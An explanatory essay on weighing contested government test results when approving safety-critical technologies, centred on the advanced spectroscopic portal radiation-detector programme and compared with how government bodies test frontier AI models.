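# How Disputed Government Test Results Should Bear on Approving Safety-Critical Technologies

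## What is being approved, who tests it, and how results come to be disputed

Governments test many of the technologies that public safety depends on. Their laboratories drive radioactive sources past the monitors that screen cargo at seaports, their inspectors carry mock weapons through airport checkpoints, and since 2023 government teams have tested advanced AI models for skill at cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. An official then decides, partly on the results, whether to grant approval, which allows someone to buy, deploy or release the technology. Its legal form ranges from a signature on a contract to a licence.

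A test result is contested when a credible party with access to at least part of the evidence disputes the result's accuracy, its meaning or its relevance to the approval. That party may be an auditor, an outside laboratory or the agency whose staff will use the equipment. The dispute makes the official's decision harder, because rejecting the result may discard good evidence and accepting it may put a faulty detector at every border crossing. The official can rarely repeat the test before the decision is due.

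Michael Chertoff, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, was in this position in 2007. His department planned to spend up to $1.2 billion on a new generation of radiation monitors and had just finished the tests meant to support the purchase. Two officials of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, then told a House subcommittee that the results could not be relied on for a decision to start full production (Aloise and Rhodes, 2007, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*).

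### Cargo screening and the ASP

Trucks and containers entering the United States go through up to two rounds of radiation screening. In primary inspection, the vehicle drives through a portal monitor, a large fixed detector that sounds an alarm if it picks up radiation. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sends any vehicle that sets off the alarm to secondary inspection. There, a second portal usually confirms the reading, and an officer scans the cargo with a handheld device to identify the radioactive material. If the handheld reading is unclear, the officer sends the data to CBP scientists. The second round is necessary because many ordinary goods, such as ceramic tiles and cat litter, are slightly radioactive, and current portals cannot distinguish them from highly enriched uranium.

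The advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP) was meant to detect radiation and identify its source at the same time. The older portals, called PVT monitors after the plastic in their detectors, polyvinyl toluene, register radiation but cannot identify its source. The ASP used crystals of sodium iodide or, in one company's version, high-purity germanium, which measure the energy of gamma rays much more finely. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so software can match the pattern to a material. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* recounts that the Department of Homeland Security began the work in 2004 and handed it the next year to a new unit, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which at one point planned to deploy about 1,400 of the machines. Congress barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary certified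 that they were a real improvement. The department gave up on using them for primary inspection in 2010 and cancelled the programme in 2011. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) later drew lessons from the programme for other purchases.

### What a screening test measures

Two numbers describe how well a screening device works. The detection probability is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a tester drives a container with hidden uranium through a portal 100 times and the alarm sounds 90 times. The detection probability in this test is 90%. If 40 out of 1,000 containers of harmless goods also set off the alarm, the false alarm rate is 4%. A container of tiles that sets off the alarm counts towards that 4% even though the tiles do emit radiation. Customs officials often call this a "nuisance alarm".

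Making the portal more sensitive raises both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, so a vendor who quotes only one of them has said very little about its performance. A more sensitive portal might catch the uranium 97 times out of 100 but also stop 120 of the 1,000 harmless containers. At a port that handles 5,000 containers a day, needless secondary inspections would rise from 200 to 600 a day.

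Where the figures come from also matters. A developmental test is meant to find and fix faults while the technology is still being built. Engineers might run the portal on a closed site, watch it miss a source, change the software and try again. In an operational test, customs officers use the finished portal at a working port, on real traffic, in bad weather and with trucks queuing. A detection probability of 90% on the closed site is useful to the engineers, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the portal will detect sources at the port.

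Officials confuse developmental and operational testing, or at least rely on one when they need the other. After the GAO's criticism, the Department of Homeland Security convened an Independent Review Team to examine the ASP tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team concluded that all the testing up to then was properly called developmental and that no independent operational testing had been done. The department had meant to use those tests as the basis for certification, the Secretary's formal statement that the ASP met the required standard.

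### Who does what

Almost every case involves five roles. A developer builds the technology, a tester tests it, a user operates it, and an approver decides whether to approve it. An auditor checks the others' work and, if the arrangement is sound, reports to someone other than the approver.

In the ASP programme, three companies (Raytheon, Thermo and Canberra) were the developers, CBP was the user and the Secretary was the approver. The GAO audited the programme for Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, advised on how many runs the formal tests needed. DNDO paid for the development, planned and ran the tests, and wanted to buy the product.

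A body in that position sets both the test and the deadline for passing it. DNDO aimed for certification by 26 June 2007 because the department wanted 225 machines in place by the end of 2008. In November 2006, officials from the Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed the draft test plan and asked for harder test materials. Aloise and Rhodes report that DNDO refused on the grounds that it could not get the materials before the deadline. A tester with no stake in the purchase could have asked for a later deadline instead.

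All of this can happen without bad faith. The Independent Review Team found no bias in the test results, although it called some aspects of the process "not ideal", and DNDO strongly disputed the GAO's criticism throughout. CBP and the Department of Energy, which had the most practical knowledge of what passes through ports, complained that they had too little part in planning and running the tests. Many of their objections therefore came after the data were in, when repeating the tests was expensive. The GAO wanted any further testing to go to a group inside the Department of Homeland Security with no ties to the purchase. The drawback is that an outside tester knows the equipment less well and will still need the developer's engineers on hand when it breaks down.

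With AI models, by contrast, the developer builds the model, runs most of the tests and normally decides whether to release it. A committee of British MPs heard evidence in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

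Two government bodies test frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. The American body, CAISI, is a centre within NIST at the Commerce Department. It took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It works under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it a version with reduced safeguards (the refusals and filters that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British body,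 UK AISI, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year. It tests models before and after release for much the same dangers, and also tests the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act without human control. Neither body can itself forbid a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" and said it was not responsible for release decisions. In a review of its first year, it added that it never endorses a particular model as safe.

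### Five things to disagree about

People who call a test result "flawed" can mean different things, and what would settle the dispute depends on which they mean.

Some disputes are about what happened in the test. DNDO described one set of ASP trials as blind, meaning that neither the testers nor the vendors knew which radioactive sources would be used. Aloise and Rhodes replied that the machines had been calibrated every day with some of the same materials. This kind of dispute can usually be settled by checking logs and questioning witnesses.

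The two sides may also agree on everything that happened in a test but disagree about whether it was well designed. Before the formal ASP tests of 2007, for example, the vendors had tuned their machines on almost all of the materials that the tests would use. A log can't settle this kind of dispute, because both sides already accept what it records. The approver needs either another test or a more modest claim based on the old one.

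A well-designed test can still be too small to produce statistically meaningful results. DNDO itself said that one series of ASP runs, Phase 3, had too few repetitions to estimate detection probability with high confidence. GAO's 2008 report *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* faulted the department for not fully disclosing the limitations of the results. A statistician with the raw data can often work out how strong a conclusion such a result supports.

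A dispute over the standard is about what counts as passing. Congress required a "significant increase in operational effectiveness" from the ASP but never defined the phrase. The department wrote its own criteria, and the GAO complained that they set a low bar. On the same measurements, the ASP could pass under one reading of the phrase and fail under another, so more measurement doesn't help until someone with authority chooses the reading.

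The last question is how much risk is acceptable. Two officials may agree that a model's safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts and still disagree about whether to release it to the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of definitions for harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society accepts, UK AISI to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits.

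In practice these arguments overlap, and a disagreement about values can look like a technical one. Some experts objected that the ASP criteria gave too much weight to reducing false alarms and too little to catching real threats. That is a complaint about the standard, but it reflects a disagreement over how many delayed trucks to accept for a slightly better chance of stopping a bomb, which more portal tests cannot settle.

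### Buying a machine and permitting a product

Approving the ASP differs in law from deciding whether to release an AI model, and the difference changes what effect a doubtful test result can have. The government was the ASP's customer, and a customer may decline to buy because the evidence of a product's value is thin, without showing that the product is dangerous or even that it fails. The seller wants the sale and so has good reason to submit the machine for testing. During the dispute, the government could withhold the main order while the PVT monitors kept screening cargo. DNDO maintained that false alarms from the old system caused large numbers of secondary inspections. But CBP officials, who had to carry out those inspections and would have liked fewer of them, told the GAO that the existing system gave the best coverage available and had no significant impact on commerce, so by their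 account waiting was tolerable.

A company that has built an AI model, by contrast, owns the product and may release it unless a law prevents this. A government must find a legal power to stop the release, and may have to defend its evidence in court. The US government has so far chosen not to create a general power of this kind. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Commerce Department used export controls when it moved against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that same month, and Transformer describes CAISI's part in the decision as peripheral.

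So an unresolved dispute kept the ASP in the warehouse but will normally leave an AI model on sale, because the law places the burden of proof differently in the two cases, and legislators can change where it falls. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, so doubt counts against the private seller. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some administration officials had likened their plans for AI to an "FDA for AI"; the text of the order later ruled that out. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026 would partly shift the burden to developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, they would have to submit certain models for government review and generally carry out the reviewers' recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead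 if the government missed its own deadline.

Governments both buy and oversee AI. NIST has agreed to support AI evaluation in purchasing by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. Officials can therefore judge the same model twice on the same evidence, once as buyers and once as regulators. A disputed finding that its safeguards are weak might be enough to keep it out of federal offices but far from enough to keep it from everyone else.

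## Setting the standard before the test

Suppose an ASP flags hidden uranium in 90 runs out of 100 and a PVT monitor flags it in 84. An official can't decide from these figures alone whether to buy the ASP. It may have passed if any improvement is enough, but it has fallen short if the law requires a gain of ten points. An official who picks the standard after seeing the figures is in effect choosing the outcome. By then, everyone involved also knows which standard suits them. An office that wants to buy the machine will call six points significant, and an auditor who dislikes the price will disagree.

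The passing mark also determines how many runs the test needs. With 100 runs of each machine, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. A tester who knew in advance that six points mattered would have planned several hundred runs of each, while one looking for a thirty-point gap would have needed far fewer.

A usable standard therefore settles six matters before the first truck drives through:

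- which system the new one must beat, and at what settings, since a PVT monitor with its sensitivity turned up is a harder rival than the same monitor at its everyday setting
- which threats count, and in what amounts
- the test conditions, such as how much metal surrounds the source (shielding) and whether naturally radioactive goods lie beside it to disguise it (masking)
- the smallest improvement that is enough
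- how confident the approver must be that the improvement is real
- whether cost counts and, if it does, who weighs it

### The July 2008 memorandum

The Department of Homeland Security had planned to certify the ASP in June 2007, a year before it defined the "significant increase in operational effectiveness" that Congress required. DNDO, CBP and the department's management directorate agreed on a definition in July 2008, three months after the next round of testing began. The definition was an unclassified memorandum of less than two pages, according to the Congressional Research Service.

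The GAO's May 2009 report lists all six criteria. The department could certify the ASP for primary or secondary inspection only if it met every criterion for that type of inspection. "Special nuclear material" here means material that could fuel a bomb, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

| Inspection | Cargo or task | What the ASP had to do | Minimum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Special nuclear material without naturally radioactive goods | Reach the correct outcome at least as often as the PVT monitor; for highly enriched uranium, do better than the PVT monitor at its working alarm settings | None |
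| Primary | Special nuclear material with naturally radioactive goods | Reach the correct outcome more often than the whole existing system | None |
| Primary | Medical or industrial isotopes that need a licence | Reach the correct outcome at least as often as the PVT monitor | None |
| Primary | Naturally radioactive goods only | Send fewer vehicles for further inspection than the PVT monitor | 80% fewer |
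| Secondary | Identifying special nuclear material | Misidentify it less often than the handheld device | Half as often |
| Secondary | Releasing vehicles correctly | Take less time on average than the handheld device | None |

An outcome seems to count as correct if the inspection ends in the right action, whatever the detector's reading. In the 2008 tests, for example, DNDO counted an officer's decision to call for technical support as correct if the cargo held a potential threat.

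Only two of the six criteria contain a number. A DNDO official told the GAO that the office had worked out the 80% figure with CBP, as a cut in innocent alarms large enough to give officers meaningful relief. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, where PVT monitors raised up to about 600 innocent alarms a day, it would have left up to about 120. That was far more than the 20 to 25 a day that DNDO's director, Vayl Oxford, had told Congress to expect in September 2007, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Science of Security, Parts I and II* (2010).

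Even so, the number was useful. When CBP tried one company's ASP at working ports in early 2009, the machine sent more vehicles to secondary inspection than the old monitors did, and CBP stopped the trial after two weeks. Because the written standard required an 80% reduction, nobody could present an increase as a pass, so the dispute was about the repair. The department said routine changes to the alarm settings should fix the problem. The GAO thought this optimistic and warned that a correction could also change how well the machine detected threats.

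### The objections and the replies

The criterion for uranium had no such number, so even a small improvement over the PVT monitor would meet it, although weak detection of uranium was one of the main reasons for building the ASP. When the GAO complained to the Senate in September 2008 that the bar was low, it also mentioned that other documents contained "seemingly stricter criteria". The National Academies, the scientific body Congress had told the department to consult, called the criteria a modest set of goals, and the House committee's briefing paper called them "weak and rather vague".

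DNDO answered that the existing system was already expected to detect some threats correctly every time, so no machine could improve on it for those threats. This is a fair defence of the criteria for plutonium and for medical and industrial isotopes, which give off a strong signal. It makes sense to require that the new machine do no worse on these materials and to look for gains elsewhere. But the defence doesn't cover highly enriched uranium, which gives off weak radiation and which the PVT monitors often missed. CBP and DNDO also had a reason for setting no figure for inspection time, which varies widely between ports and types of cargo.

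The uranium criterion also had a less obvious fault. It compared the machines at the PVT monitor's working alarm settings, which followed Department of Energy guidance from 2002 and 2003. Department officials told the GAO that the guidance assumed light shielding because the PVT monitor could not detect certain nuclear materials behind anything heavier. They had not analysed how much shielding a smuggler could use. In the 2008 tests in Nevada, the ASP did better than the PVT monitor when the shielding was close to the level in the guidance. With slightly less shielding, both machines frequently found the material, and with somewhat more, both had difficulty. The ASP could therefore have met the criterion by doing better only within a narrow range of shielding, close to a level chosen to suit the older machine's limits.

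The department called this account misleading because, it argued, a fair comparison would include the whole system, including the handheld devices used in secondary inspection. That is a sensible way to judge a border checkpoint, but the GAO could point out that the department's own criterion for shielded material in primary inspection compared the ASP only with the PVT monitor. Because the criterion was in writing, the department could not easily change the comparison after the results came in.

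The memorandum did not specify the types, amounts or arrangements of threat material to be used in testing, and none of the six criteria states a level of confidence. When the Congressional Research Service asked, DNDO officials said they would use the Nevada tests to answer the questions about nuclear material and trials with real traffic to answer the one about inspection time. These omissions mattered because the GAO judged that the Nevada tests had enough runs to reveal relatively large differences between the machines, while a small one was enough to meet the uranium criterion. Such a test could have missed a small real gain or shown one that was due to chance.

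The memorandum also did not settle how much evidence certification required. The GAO wanted DNDO to finish its injection studies first. These are computer simulations that add the recorded signal of a threat to readings from real cargo, so that analysts can try far more combinations than a test site can stage. The department replied that its own experts and those of the Department of Energy had found the studies useful but unnecessary for certification.

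The longest argument was over which monitor the ASP should be compared with. PVT monitors used energy windowing, a software technique that makes them more sensitive by comparing the radiation in several broad energy bands. CBP had repeatedly urged DNDO to find out how much more the technique could improve the monitors. DNDO collected the necessary data during the 2008 tests but had not paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to analyse them. The GAO wanted the department to compare the ASP with a PVT monitor at its full potential. The department replied that experts believed the technique had already produced most of the improvement it could.

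The department may well have been right about that, as the GAO conceded. But if the ASP needs to be only slightly better than the PVT monitor to pass, a slight improvement to the PVT monitor can make the ASP fail. Expert judgement was therefore a poor substitute for analysing data that DNDO already had. By mid-2009 the department had spent more than $235 million on the ASP. The GAO records that DNDO spent $2.6 million in fiscal year 2010 and $1.8 million in 2012 on improving the PVT monitors.

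Some flaws favoured the ASP, but at least one worked against it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the memorandum tied all comparisons to existing inspection procedures. A machine that detects and identifies in one step might do better under procedures designed for it, but the criteria gave no credit for that possible improvement. The service also noted that the memorandum was an internal document, which any Secretary could revise or discard. The standard was therefore only partly fixed, because the approver could still change it after the test.

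### Whether cost counts

The criteria compared one ASP with one PVT monitor without considering their cost. The GAO estimated the lifetime cost, including installation, at about $822,000 for a standard ASP and $308,000 for a PVT monitor, so three ASPs would cost about as much as eight PVT monitors. DNDO's estimates were closer, at about $800,000 and $425,000. The prospect of buying ASPs had already affected the budget years earlier. According to the GAO, CBP expected in February 2003 to equip the ports with PVT monitors for at most $484 million. By December 2004, when the programme had grown and was expected to include ASPs, CBP expected to spend $1.3 billion.

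A standard can reasonably leave out cost. Engineers can certify that a machine works better without deciding whether it is worth the money, provided that someone else then compares its costs and benefits. The department said a cost-benefit analysis would inform the Secretary's decision. In March 2009 it told the GAO that its current analysis was a reasonable basis for decisions about the programme. When the GAO asked for a copy, DNDO replied that the analysis was not yet complete.

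DNDO had finished an earlier cost-benefit analysis in May 2006, and the GAO sharply criticized it that October. Its central assumption was that an ASP would correctly identify highly enriched uranium 95% of the time. NIST's analysis of DNDO's 2005 prototype tests in Nevada found much lower rates. The prototypes from the three companies that won contracts identified bare uranium in 70% to 88% of cases. When masking material lay beside the uranium, they identified it in 53%, 45% and 17% of cases.

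Oxford replied that the 2005 tests were meant for choosing between suppliers, not for establishing what the finished machines could do, and that DNDO would test again before full production. Prototypes do improve, and a forecast may allow for that, but DNDO did not explain to the GAO how or when the machines would reach 95%. It said the figure came from the ASP's performance specification, but the GAO found no such requirement for uranium there. An analysis that included both the measured and the hoped-for figures would have shown how much the case for buying the machines depended on the improvement.

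The treatment of the older machine was harder to defend. DNDO assumed that a PVT monitor would cost $130,959, the highest published price, when the department was paying about $55,000. Oxford said the contract would soon expire and prices would probably rise, but officials at the Pacific Northwest laboratory expected the future price to be lower than DNDO's figure. DNDO also counted only five years of maintenance for machines it expected to last ten, which left out about $181 million for the ASPs. It counted the savings from fewer false alarms but gave no value to the threats either machine would miss.

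That last omission matters most, because the National Academies thought the ASP programme's costs would probably exceed its economic benefits, so the reduced risk of nuclear terrorism would have to make up the difference. Nobody can estimate that risk very precisely. The Academies suggested a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the cost. For example, if the ASPs cost an extra $1 billion over ten years and an attack would do $100 billion of damage, they would have to lower the chance of an attack in that decade by one percentage point to pay for themselves. An official can at least ask whether the test results make a reduction of that size believable.

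### Thresholds for AI models

Several AI developers publish capability thresholds. Each describes a dangerous skill, and the company promises to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that has the skill. A seller in the ASP programme wants its portal to meet the standard, but a developer that uses a capability threshold to decide on release would rather its model stayed below it, so a half-hearted test makes release easier.

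Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model gives "substantial help" to someone breaking into a power company's network. "Substantial" is as vague as "significant". The company still has to say whether it is comparing the model with a search engine or with last year's model, whether the person is a student or a professional, what tools the model may use, and how much time the help must save. If it leaves these matters open, its staff can settle them after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching. British MPs heard evidence in 2026 that companies set different thresholds and judge their own compliance, which suggests that outsiders would struggle even to compare two companies' answers.

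The US government has chosen a secret standard. The executive order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

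This threshold determines which models the government asks to see early. The order sets no standard that a covered model must meet before release, so even a perfectly accurate benchmark result would not show whether the model should be released. Democratic congressman Don Beyer complained of the "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

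A developer that can't see the threshold can't tell whether the agency placed its model on the correct side of it. It also can't rerun the benchmark to look for errors, or find out whether a rival's model faced the same threshold. Levi and colleagues advise developers to start assessing their models' cyber skills and to obtain security clearances for staff, which might let some of them see more. They also warn that companies that stay out of the voluntary scheme may be at a disadvantage for government contracts, so a mistaken designation could cost a company money as well as delay it. The public is in an even worse position, since it can't know whether the threshold is strict or lax, or whether officials moved it after seeing a particular model's score.

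There are good reasons to keep part of such a standard secret, since attackers could learn from published test tasks and developers could train their models on them. In the ASP standard, the type and amount of shielding in the Department of Energy's guidance were classified because those details could have helped a smuggler. But the criteria were public, and the GAO's auditors could examine the guidance and report in general terms that it assumed only light shielding. The government could divide an AI standard the same way. It could publish the kinds of attack the benchmark covers, the human or machine performance with which it compares a model, and the margin that counts, while keeping the tasks secret and letting a cleared auditor check both parts.

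## Checking how the test was designed

Once the standard is written down, a reviewer can check whether the planned test can show that a machine meets it. The best time to check is before the first run, when fixing a flaw only requires revising the plan. Many reviewers start later, as the GAO did with the ASP, and have to work from the test plan, the logs and the results.

The reviewer also needs to know whether each fault raises or lowers the new technology's measured advantage. The ASP tests were meant to measure how much more often the ASP got the right answer than the existing system did. A fault enlarges that difference if it raises the ASP's score or lowers the existing system's. Suppose the ASP scores 90% and the existing system 60%. If an easy test added 10 points to the first score and an unfair procedure took 15 from the second, the real gain is 5 points instead of 30. Reviewers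 can seldom estimate the size of such effects, but they can usually work out the direction.

DNDO ran the formal tests in February and March 2007 at the Nevada Test Site, the only place where it could use real uranium and plutonium. Its staff sent loaded containers past three ASPs and four PVT monitors to compare the existing system with two alternatives, one with ASPs only in secondary inspection and one with ASPs in both primary and secondary inspection. Phase 1, which was meant to support certification, had 15 to 60 runs per test.

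### Had the vendors seen the test?

Before the formal tests, the contractors used "dry runs" to check their software against sample materials and improve it, and the testers used "dress rehearsals" to learn what data to expect and where errors were likely. Both are normal in development, but the rehearsals were too similar to the formal tests. Aloise and Rhodes found that the two used almost all the same materials and most of the same combinations.

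The gamma-ray pattern that an ASP looks for changes with the metal and cargo around the source. A contractor who has recorded one piece of uranium behind one steel plate can tune the software to recognise exactly that arrangement. A smuggler's uranium will look different. Rehearsal of this kind therefore raises the ASP's score above what it would achieve at a port, while a PVT monitor, which identifies nothing, has much less to gain from it. (Testers of AI models call a similar fault contamination.)

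DNDO had support on this point. The Independent Review Team reported that the machines' settings were locked for the formal tests and that operators did not know the order of the threat objects. Sandia National Laboratories, which ran a separate set of tests for DNDO, saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the ASPs' performance. In September 2008 the GAO, where Aloise and Rhodes worked, said Sandia's finding did not answer its complaint, because the GAO had called the test methods biased and Sandia was defending the data.

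The GAO made the stronger argument. Locked settings stop a vendor from adjusting the machine during the test, but they still reflect what the vendor learned beforehand. In the National Academies' *Testing and Analyses of the ASP and PVT/RIID Systems*, an expert committee accepted that operators could not have biased the results during a run, because the software raised the alarms. But it objected to using the same sources for set-up and testing, and did not think DNDO's limited choice of sources excused this.

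A reviewer can find this fault by comparing the materials used in rehearsal with those used in the formal test and checking when the software was last changed. If a few materials appear only in the formal test, a noticeably lower score on those is a sign that the system was tuned to the rehearsal materials. Testers can avoid this problem by reserving some sources for the formal test, as DNDO did in 2008 when it used uranium and plutonium sources that had not appeared in any earlier test or calibration.

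The review should also mention that vendors were present at the test. ASP contractors were on site in Nevada to repair their machines when the test director asked and to monitor the data as it came in. Staff from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did the same for the PVT monitors, so both types of machine had support. Such help is tolerable in a developmental test, but the National Academies wanted contractors kept strictly out of operational tests, where a highly trained "golden crew" can make a machine look easier to run than it is.

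### Was the test hard enough?

To imitate a smuggler who hides uranium among radioactive goods, DNDO chose masking materials about as radioactive as the average cargo at the New York Container Terminal. Officials from the Department of Energy's laboratories warned in November 2006 that these were too weak to hide nuclear material, and that far more radioactive cargo regularly passed through foreign ports. DNDO turned down their request to address this because of its June deadline. Aloise and Rhodes supported the laboratories with data from one European port, where a significant share of the cargo, some of it possibly bound for the United States, gave off more radiation than the average for cargo that typically sets off alarms.

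DNDO replied that its materials represented the average, and the Independent Review Team's figures support this. But a smuggler can choose the container, and a small share of the New York cargo was radioactive enough that it might have masked some of the threat objects. DNDO also said it had never meant the masking materials to show the limits of what the ASP could detect. In its plan for the special tests, however, it described the Nevada tests as designed to measure the ASP's "capabilities and limitations". It also had reason to look for those limits, since the prototypes had performed worst on masked uranium in 2005.

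Weak masking probably favoured the ASPs, even though every machine faced the same materials, because it conceals a kind of failure to which they are more prone. Strongly radioactive cargo sets off a PVT monitor whatever is hidden inside, and the container goes to secondary inspection. An ASP may recognise the tiles, miss the uranium and let the truck go. Later tests are consistent with this. Oxford (2008), in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, reported that PVT monitors raised more alarms than ASPs on masked nuclear material in Phase 3. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), the Academies' final report on the programme, the ASPs also did worse than the existing system on such material in 2008.

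An easy test often produces perfect scores. If a portal finds the uranium in every run, nobody can tell whether it would fail with one more pallet of tiles or only with ten. A reviewer should also ask for the full range of radiation in real cargo, because an average hides the containers a smuggler would prefer. The reviewer should also read the correspondence about suggestions the testers refused.

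The National Academies recommended increasing the masking or shielding step by step until the machine fails. Customs could then send every container above that level of radiation to secondary inspection. The Academies also wanted some test cases to come from red teams, whose members try to think like smugglers. If there really is no time to test harder materials, the testers can still narrow the claim. "The ASP identifies uranium in average cargo" might have been defensible in June 2007 if the rehearsals had not biased the results.

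### Did the rival get a fair trial?

DNDO wrote in its test plan that its staff would follow CBP's procedures as closely as possible when using the handheld detectors. But in the formal tests DNDO left out the step in which officers refer a threat or an unclear reading to CBP's scientists, an omission CBP officials noticed when they reviewed the results. Readings that a scientist might have resolved during an inspection at a port therefore stayed unclear in the tests, which made the existing system look worse than it is and the ASP's advantage look larger.

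In reply, Oxford told a House subcommittee that handhelds returned "unknown" in up to 60% of cases and that the scientists could not possibly handle them all. The Independent Review Team's assumptions implied at least 40,000 referrals a year, but officers sent about 3,000. A test that passed every unclear reading to a scientist would give the old system help that it rarely got at the ports. DNDO estimated that with ASPs in secondary inspection, only 3,000 to 4,000 cases a year would need a scientist, few enough for scientists to review them all.

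Whether the measurements supported buying ASPs depended on who resolved the unknown readings. Oxford reported the team's calculation that if scientists resolved all of them, replacing handhelds with ASPs would not change the chance of missing any of the 13 threat objects in Phase 1. If officers resolved many of them themselves, ASPs could substantially cut the chance of entry for nine of the 13 objects, and for most of those nine by at least 20 to 30%.

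Oxford was right that a written procedure is poor evidence of what officers do. But his figures alone are not enough to justify the ASP. If officers skip a useful step because the laboratory is too small, a bigger laboratory is another remedy, and the comparison should include it.

A tester can also make the competing detector look better than it is. A tester who knows where the uranium is can hold a handheld detector right beside it. DNDO calculated that, for a source near the centre of a loaded container, one handheld reading effectively covers about 2% of the container's surface, and that scanning the whole surface by hand as evenly as an ASP does would take about an hour. The National Academies' committee watched officers at ports and saw the procedure vary between inspections, even with the same officer.

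A reviewer needs the agency's written procedure, to compare with the test script line by line, and a record of how often officers carry out each step. In 2008, DNDO partly fixed the fault by having real CBP officers use the handhelds and by including the scientists' analysis. A fuller fix would be to report results for the procedure both as written and as officers practise it.

### Who knew what was in the container?

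The special tests were DNDO's best answer to the criticism of the rehearsals. Sandia ran them at DNDO's request, using 12 combinations of threat, masking and shielding that differed from those in the rehearsals and the formal tests. Oxford (2007), in *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention*, wrote that they were meant to find weaknesses in the test plan. If the vendors had merely tuned their machines to the formal test, scores should have dropped on the unfamiliar combinations. Similar scores would have suggested that the tuning did little harm.

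The special tests can reveal tuning only if the combinations are new to the machines. But the vendors' machines were exposed to some of the same nuclear sources during daily calibration, which could have shrunk or eliminated any drop in performance caused by tuning. That makes the special tests more likely to find no bias, which indirectly helps the ASP.

DNDO also did not consult NIST on the number of runs. Having too few runs does not bias a score in either direction, since chance can raise it as easily as lower it. But these tests were meant to detect a drop in scores, and in a small test a real drop can easily be mistaken for chance. A finding of "no sign of bias" from such a test is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The National Academies record that NIST later compared the special results with the standard ones, which was useful but could not make up for the missing runs.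 Sandia said the tests were never meant to show that the ASPs met particular requirements, and it recommended more rigour in DNDO's testing.

The calibration log is the first document to request. Dates matter too, because without them a reviewer can't tell whether the writer of a test plan chose the cases before seeing any results. DNDO told the GAO about the special tests on 30 May 2007, after it had scored the formal ones, and the plan it supplied three weeks later did not include the dates of the special tests. A sound blind test needs an outsider to choose the sources, a statistician to set the number of runs in advance, and calibration sources that are not used in the test.

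Reviewers should also be willing to accept some faults. In 2008 DNDO sent the same threat object through the portals repeatedly before changing to the next. Textbook practice is to mix the order so that, for example, a machine that drifts during the day does not spoil one set of results. The National Academies' committee looked for serious harm from this, found none, and accepted that DNDO had good practical reasons.

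### Injection studies and models

Even a well-designed physical test covers only a tiny part of what could come through a port. Loading and unloading a container takes time, the uranium has to stay in Nevada, and a smuggler can combine almost any goods with any thickness of metal. After the Department of Energy complained about masking, DNDO called a conference of technical experts on 27 June 2007, who agreed that injection studies might help fill the gap.

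An injection study adds together spectra, which are counts of gamma rays at each energy. Scientists at national laboratories recorded the spectra of threat sources, and ASPs at the New York Container Terminal had recorded those of ordinary cargo. The ASP's software then had to find the threat in the combined spectrum.

Aloise and Rhodes thought such simulations inferior to tests with real nuclear and masking materials. They cited a December 2006 report to DNDO from the Pacific Northwest laboratory, which found injection studies particularly useful for comparing algorithms but warned against treating the results as a measure of the system's vulnerability. That warning is physically sound. The injected signal has never passed through the cargo to which the computer adds it, and that cargo would have absorbed or scattered some of the rays, so the simulated threat can be too easy to find. Injection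 studies also test only the software and would not reveal, for example, a badly built detector. The GAO later pressed DNDO to finish the studies before certification, but still only as a supplement to physical tests.

The National Academies agreed that simulations mean little without physical tests, but thought DNDO should do far more modelling. Their committee wanted a computer model that covered the source, the cargo and the detector. Scientists would use it to predict the mixture of shielding and masking at which the ASP succeeds about half the time, and testers in Nevada would then build and test that arrangement. If the result differed from the prediction by more than chance could explain, the scientists would correct the model and try again. Once the two agreed, the scientists could apply the model with more confidence to arrangements nobody had tested.

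This makes good use of expensive runs, because a test near the point of failure is most likely to expose a bad model. In the 2008 tests, DNDO examined shielding and masking separately, although most nuclear security experts expected a smuggler to use both, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology. The two effects do not simply add together, so separate tests can't determine how the ASP would perform against both at once. A model checked against a few combined runs could have given at least a reasoned estimate.

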